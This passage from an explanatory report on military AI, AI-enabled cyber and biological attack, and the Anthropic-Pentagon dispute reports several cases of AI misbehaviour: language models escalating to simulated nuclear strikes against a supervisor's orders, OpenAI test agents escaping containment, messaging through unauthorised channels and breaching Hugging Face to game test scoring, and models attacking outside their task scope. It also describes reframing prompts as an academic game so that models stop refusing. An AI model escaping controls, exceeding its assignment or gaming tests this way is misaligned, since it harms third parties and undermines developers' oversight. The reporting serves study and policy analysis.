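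The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said the system's output was not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. In both accounts, software gathered information about suspected militants and people approved the strikes. The accounts differ over whether that approval was a meaningful check, and outsiders can't settle this without the army's records.

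Even by the officers' account, commanders rather than software decided how many civilian deaths the army would accept in a strike. The software mattered because it supplied enough names for the army to apply this permissive rule thousands of times.

### Guiding a munition: drones in Ukraine

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their aircraft just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill or building. Terminal guidance software takes over for this last stretch. Once the pilot has marked a target in the video image, the software needs no radio link. It stores the target's appearance, finds it again in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep it in the centre of the picture.

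*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of manually flown drones at 10 to 20 per cent and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an attacker would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Such rates vary a great deal with the target and the jamming, and the software's makers have an interest in quoting high ones. Armies also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a long optical fibre that unspools behind it.

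A person has still chosen the target, so this isn't an autonomous weapon. But the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view, or to correct the software if it confuses one car with another. The step to full autonomy is also small, because software that can recognise a tank after a pilot has marked it is close to being able to look for tanks by itself.

Some developers say they have already taken that step. In 2023 the maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had carried out some attacks without human oversight. Outsiders have little way to confirm such claims because, as Anews notes, public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a given attack. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that people still flew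 most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control and that the drones didn't really cooperate with one another.

### Selecting and attacking unaided: air defence

The clearest examples of weapons that select and attack targets on their own are old defensive systems. Scharre notes that countries have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once a warship's crew activates this mode, the system detects incoming missiles and fires at them without further approval. Armed forces have seldom used these modes in combat.

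Automated air defence systems have had fatal accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By some accounts, that unit's crew had only meant to make its launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

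A person approved shooting down the Tornado but, according to that account, not the F/A-18. The two accidents belong in different rows of the table, though the result was the same.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot observe a language model advising a president in a nuclear crisis, so they use simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the decision-makers of rival nations, and another model determined the consequences of their moves. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or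 nuclear action. Those models are now obsolete, but Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2025 test by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer contest, run at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and told only that model that it was accidental.

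The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces on the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both seats in the game it played against itself, so the difference between Claude and Gemini is a single appearance. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made a less extreme choice that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

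In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models, but when the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look far more restrained than it was.

The game's rules explain part of the high rate of nuclear use. The side that took the more escalatory action on a turn generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning to the leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently under identical conditions, so the set-up can't have dictated their choices. That is a good answer to the charge that the models were merely acting out the Cold War, but it doesn't show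 how often any player trying to win under these rules would use nuclear weapons. Nobody had people play the same game, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95 per cent.

Other experimental designs give much lower rates. In Payne's earlier *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models in geopolitical scenarios could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate, and they escalated in only one of more than 700 valid decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 per cent of answers (the Chinese model ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

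Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so two officers who asked a model the same question a minute apart could easily receive different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The phrasing of a question can determine whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Games may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike in a real decision. They could also understate the danger from a user who knows how to phrase a request.

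A simulation cannot show how real command would work, because a real leader has advisers, allies, uncertain intelligence and a family who might die. No one proposes to give a language model the power to launch nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep that decision. The more likely risk is that a model shapes the options a tired staff officer gives a commander. Researchers would have to study officers working with a model to measure that risk, but these experiments mostly study models alone.

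### Precision, protection and speed

Supporters of military AI first point to human error. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts who had watched a car for hours mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and do not need to shoot first to save themselves. A weapon that can recognise its target can also carry a smaller warhead than one that must destroy everything nearby.

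Greater precision reduces the harm from each strike but may not reduce the total. If an army halves the number of civilians killed per strike, and AI lets it find and strike four times as many targets, twice as many civilians die. Reports from Gaza suggest this could happen, since the system's main attraction was that it produced targets faster.

Machines also protect the soldiers who use them. A drone can scout a building or carry supplies along a shelled road without risking a soldier's life, and a government has a duty to protect the people it sends to fight. Critics reply that leaders who expect few casualties may go to war more readily. That objection applies equally to long-range missiles and remotely piloted drones, so it is a weak reason to single out AI.

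The strongest case for full autonomy is defence against missiles. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, travelling at 900 metres a second, arrives in about 28 seconds. If several come at once from different directions, a crew cannot approve each shot. Warships also usually operate where there are few civilians, and hardly anything harmless flies at a ship that fast. The Patriot accidents show that the risk to friendly aircraft remains, but a ban on automatic defence could lead to the deaths of a whole crew.

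None of this carries over easily to an autonomous weapon that hunts people in a town.

### Law, accountability and the human check

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. A trained model may be good at distinguishing a tank from a bus, but it will be much less reliable at distinguishing a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or at detecting that a wounded man is trying to surrender. Whether civilian deaths would be excessive depends on the purpose of the attack and the state of the battle, so judging it is not a recognition task. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias, and called for some autonomous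 weapons to be banned and the rest regulated.

Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, as governments that oppose new rules point out. A commander who releases one in a crowded market is breaking the law today. The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that users cannot reliably predict or limit what such weapons will do. A commander cannot judge whether an attack would be proportionate without knowing roughly what the weapon will hit. That judgement becomes easier as the user narrows the target, the area and the time, so a missile defence system that runs for ten minutes at sea raises fewer legal problems than a drone that searches a city for a day.

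It is difficult to hold a person accountable when nobody intended the result, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. If a weapon kills a family because its software misidentified their car as a military vehicle, the commander may have followed every instruction and the programmer may never have imagined the situation. The state can still owe compensation, and a court could convict a commander who knew that the weapon was unreliable. But the less foreseeable the error, the harder it is to hold a person responsible. Human soldiers also make unforeseeable mistakes, but an army can question them afterwards.

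The usual remedy is to keep a person in charge of each decision, but this is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Scharre compares it to the behaviour of early users of Tesla's Autopilot, some of whom died after trusting the system too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the result may not hold for trained officers, but it suggests that an introductory course on AI could make some officers worse at checking it.

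Human review of software's recommendations is most useful when the reviewer has enough time, has information the software lacks, and is not penalised for rejecting a recommendation. The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza fail the first condition and may fail the other two. An army could test its reviewers by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations into their work and counting how many they reject.

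#### Speed of escalation

Competition may lead armies to give up even this check, because an army whose systems wait for human approval could lose to one whose systems act without it. Scharre fears that each side will speed up because the other might. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms reacting to one another have caused sudden crashes in share prices. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too sharply, but no similar authority could halt two armies, so a "flash war" could spread before either government understood what had started it.

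Scharre's other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. An AI might have reached the same conclusion, but nobody could have trained or properly tested it on real surprise nuclear attacks, because there have been none.

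Scharre expects the shift to warfare at machine speed to take decades and describes armed forces as reluctant to give up control. Better surveillance can calm a crisis by making a surprise attack harder to prepare. American intelligence saw Russia gathering its forces before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and warned its allies, but this did not stop the war. Concern about speed is a good reason to keep automatic weapons away from borders and nuclear forces, but a much weaker reason to oppose software that helps analysts read reports.

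### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In most of these arguments, governments decide which uses of AI to allow, but in 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to set its own limits. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use any technology it acquired for every lawful purpose, and would not let a private company dictate how it operated.

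Both positions are reasonable up to a point. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, and a commander needs to know that a tool won't refuse in the middle of an operation. But "every lawful purpose" is a weak limit where there is little law. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and Scharre points out that official US policy does not require a human in the loop, though senior officers often talk as if it did. The Pentagon was in effect asking Anthropic to rely on policies that the Pentagon could change.

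The talks collapsed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk the same day, a label the government had previously kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. The formal designations followed in March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

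Anthropic won the first case. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation in March, remarking that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it was worried. On 27 August she ruled the designation unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, that the company had no backdoor into models running on national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

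Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

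A future government could apply much the same reasoning to any leading developer, not only Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and supply updates. Google faced milder consequences when it chose not to renew its part in Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. Other companies took over the work, but the government did not bar its contractors from using Google's products.

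The appeals ruling covers only work for the Defense Department, so other agencies may still buy from Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had extended a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

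The Pentagon has not softened its position on Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of restrictions than the two prohibitions at the centre of the court cases. The government has nevertheless kept talking to the company about its Mythos model, and Judge Lin cited those talks as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

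## AI as a means of cyber and biological attack

Spies, criminals and terrorists can get much the same models as armies. The damage they can do with these models depends partly on how their victims use them. A thief can use a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, for example, but the bank can use the same model to find and fix the flaw first.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

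The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully, compared with how hard it is to defend. Political scientists first used the term for the conquest of territory, but every kind of attack has its own balance. One way to measure it is by cost. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is three to one. This measure assumes that the ratio stays the same as spending grows, so that $6 million would beat $2 million.

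Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this balance often changes as both sides spend more. A wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as good, because an attacker can simply go round the half wall. In 1940 the German army went round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost.

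Their main example for AI is software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, the defender finds and repairs D of them, and each side's discoveries are random. On average, the attacker is left with

A × (N − D) ÷ N

flaws to exploit. In a system with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number falls back to 9, and at 100 each it is zero. So attackers gain first, and defenders gain once they have found most of the flaws. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides.

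The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, which is doubtful because companies keep changing their software. It also assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

Slow repairs matter at least as much. If defenders repair only 60 per cent of the flaws they find, an attacker in the same example has 35 usable flaws when each side finds 50, and 40 when each side finds all 100. If defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, the attacker has more usable flaws the more both sides search.

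*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related objection, that the defender's eventual advantage depends on organisations investing in defence. Leading technology companies do invest, but many other organisations lag behind, and for them general improvements in AI may only make attackers more capable.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful. It gave Claude a false purpose for the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

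Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes on work that included deciding to attack.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which reduced the labour they saved.

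Several outsiders doubted Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would help other organisations look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The AI scientist Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious research to have open-weight models regulated out of existence.

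Anthropic benefits when people think Claude is powerful, although the episode also exposed a failure of its safeguards. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is based on the company's own records and its own definition of tactical work, so it is best read as a rough estimate. Anthropic's less dramatic finding, that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available tools, is easier to accept. AI gave them more labour, but there is little sign that it gave them new techniques.

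In 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that AI tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators were still working, and the government had not identified the tools.

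### Simulated attacks

Real attacks seldom show how much a model could do without help. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported the first complete success. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

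With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before.

Neither range had active defenders. The models started with access to the network and were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can take over a small, poorly protected network once it has been given access, but not whether it could gain access by itself, avoid detection, or keep going while a security team tried to remove it.

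A rough calculation shows how much defenders might matter. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting a team that then stopped the attack, only 19 per cent of attacks would escape notice. A model that succeeds in 6 of 10 undefended attempts would then succeed about 12 per cent of the time. Each company would be much safer, but an attacker who tried 30 could still expect to break into three or four.

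#### A harder range

AISI spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but in December AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

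A set-up error also helped the models in these runs by giving them access to internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, though they still had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one Windows protection, and the network was smaller and tidier than a real company's. The network ran automatic security software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.

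Peter Haigh of the NCSC therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Both points are fair, and the second is worrying for companies whose networks are less secure than AISI's.

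Progress may have been slowest in avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on individual network attack challenges, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on evasion, up from 51. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

OpenAI nevertheless placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A model meets that threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Irregular's result doesn't necessarily contradict the rating, since a target can be hardened without being fully hardened, but the rating depends heavily on what counts as "hardened".

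### The same skill in defenders' hands

A model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner secure it. AISI used several frontier models for two weeks to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Staff fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Mozilla's hundreds of repairs to Firefox are evidence of this defensive use on a larger scale.

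Defenders have some advantages in this work. They can see their own source code, test a copy of the network without worrying about alarms, and stop when they like. At $168 a run, a company could test its network every week for less than $9,000 a year in computing costs, far less than a security engineer's salary.

But it would need permission to use the model that way, because the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has the safeguards that AISI switched off. Restricted releases also tend to exclude small companies.

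Companies also have to act on what the model finds. Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them. He admitted that little of his advice was new. Many organisations have ignored it for years, and some cannot easily switch off old systems their daily work depends on.

### Biological attack

There is much less evidence about biological attack, because a pathogen has to be made in a laboratory and nobody can responsibly run a realistic test. Models do very well on written questions about biology, but a person can know every step of a procedure and still fail at it, since much laboratory skill comes from practice. Similarly, the drug-discovery model proposed thousands of toxic molecules, but someone would still have had to make them.

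In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of dual-use tasks in a real laboratory, using either the language models of mid-2025 or only the internet. They registered the study's design in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped novices complete the whole procedure.

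The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. So few people finished that even a large benefit would have been hard to detect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect roughly seven times in ten.

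Some official and company assessments are more worrying. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025, summarised two years of AISI's work and said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI took a comparable precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, and both companies have kept such protections on their later flagship models.

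These findings can differ from the trial's without either being wrong, because neither settles whether the danger exists. The developer considers whether it can be confident of safety, whereas the trial tests whether the evidence is strong enough to be confident of harm. The same weak evidence can therefore lead a developer to add safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a danger and a trial to find no significant effect.

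In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. A better plan would give an attacker some help, but it doesn't show whether they could do the laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues measured. Developers worry about people with some laboratory training as well as novices. A trained person might be stuck on one problem that a model could solve, whereas a novice might never get far enough to encounter it.

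Another reason for caution is that the models in the trial are well over a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial remains good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn almost anyone into a capable virologist. It provides much less evidence about trained biologists, or about novices using a model from late 2026.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had told them to. The Chinese hackers, by contrast, chose their victims, as a terrorist would.

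OpenAI had been internally testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

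METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another outside group. An agent here is a copy of a model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

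The agents' goal came from the test. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's findings in July, explained that the agents were searching the company's datasets for answers that would help them pass. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Such intentions are hard to establish from a machine's records, but on both Fortune's and METR's accounts, the models used another company's computers to try to get a better mark.

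OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop also reported that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

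It also took a while to realise whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so.

The outside investigation was also limited. OpenAI had requested it, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but not the months in which the behaviour developed, so the public depends on OpenAI's own report for those months.

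#### What it means for containment

Most discussion of containment concerns people who copy or misuse a model. In this case, the developer still had its model, but its own test environment failed to contain it. Wider efforts at containment depend on this literal kind, because a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading has to assume that the laboratories developing it can at least keep it inside.

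A test environment is harder to secure when it has to contain many agents. If it had a 99.9 per cent chance of containing any one agent, and the agents acted independently, at least one of 1,200 would get out about 70 per cent of the time. These agents did not act independently, because they shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

OpenAI can reply that the test conditions were unusual, and a heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring about those products, but it also means that an unreleased and highly capable model ran with less protection than the models anyone could use. Evaluators have a reason to turn safeguards off, since they cannot otherwise find out what a model is capable of. But this makes a model more likely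 to use dangerous abilities while it is being tested for them than at most other times.

On 28 July, monitors at the UK government's AISI noticed data leaving one of its test systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes. They had given the agent internet access and switched off its filters to imitate what a capable attacker might have. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought the model had clearly gone beyond its assignment but had not broken any explicit prohibition. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

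Clearer instructions might prevent some of these cases, but nobody can list every forbidden action in advance. In September AISI reported on a simulation in which models could attack software suppliers outside the scope of their task. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. One simulation can't establish a trend, but this one gives no reason to expect more capable models to stay within their instructions automatically.

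Deterrence also works less well against an attack that nobody ordered, because threats of punishment work on people who are deciding whether to attack. The threat would have to encourage developers to be careful, which is closer to how the law treats a chemical plant than to how states treat an enemy. Victims may also blame the wrong party. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a power company during an international crisis, its government might have spent those days suspecting a foreign army.

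The escaped agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. It could not have recalled the model if the weights had been published. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

### Patches and vaccines

Defenders can usually repair software much faster than they can protect people from a new disease. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that patches are relatively easy to make, usually remove the flaw completely, and go out through automatic updates. A patch can therefore reach most phones and browsers within days.

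A vaccine takes far longer, even when everything goes well. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but manufacturers still had to produce billions of doses and health services had to administer them. AI might shorten the design stage, but trials would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and people who refused the vaccine would remain unimmunised.

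Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point is also harder to reach in biology. A software company may eventually find most of the flaws in a program, but nobody can find and block every way a pathogen might harm the body. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model, which may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Better AI does not guarantee the defender an advantage if finding a cure is harder than designing the agent.

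Biological attackers face difficulties that hackers do not. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they may infect themselves or their own side. Some defences, such as masks, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, work against many diseases and can be used before anyone identifies the pathogen. So a biological attack is probably much harder to carry out than a cyberattack, but its damage is probably also much harder to repair.

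Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months therefore helps defenders more against cyber attacks than against biological ones. Mozilla could repair hundreds of software flaws in a single month. A vaccine developer with a four-month head start, working at the record pace of 2020, would still have needed about seven more months.

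## Whether there is an AI arms race and what it does

A delay of a few months helps defenders only if developers and governments will accept it. The argument's fourth premise is that they won't, because each expects its rivals to use the time to get ahead.

### What counts as an arms race

In an arms race, each side builds up mainly in response to the other. Britain and Germany were in one before the First World War. In 1909 the British feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its battleship programme, so they ordered eight battleships, twice as many as some ministers had wanted. Without the German fleet they would have built fewer. By the same test, there is an AI arms race only if states are building military AI and would build much less of it if their rivals built much less too.

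Commercial rivalry can look like an arms race from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic fear losing customers to each other, and they would still be in a hurry if China had no AI industry. States can also compete to use a technology widely and well, whoever invented it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) distinguishes five races that people often treat as one. States and companies compete to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for it and to apply it in armies and intelligence services. The fifth is an effort to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Only the military competition is an arms race by definition, although the pursuit of AGI would become one if governments wanted AGI mainly as a weapon.

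Whether the competition is between companies or between states affects what anyone can do about it. A government can pass a law that binds all the companies in its territory, but nobody can pass one that binds all governments. A state may also fear for its survival if it falls behind, while a company may be sold. *ai race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore warns that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely.

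### Whether the United States and China are racing

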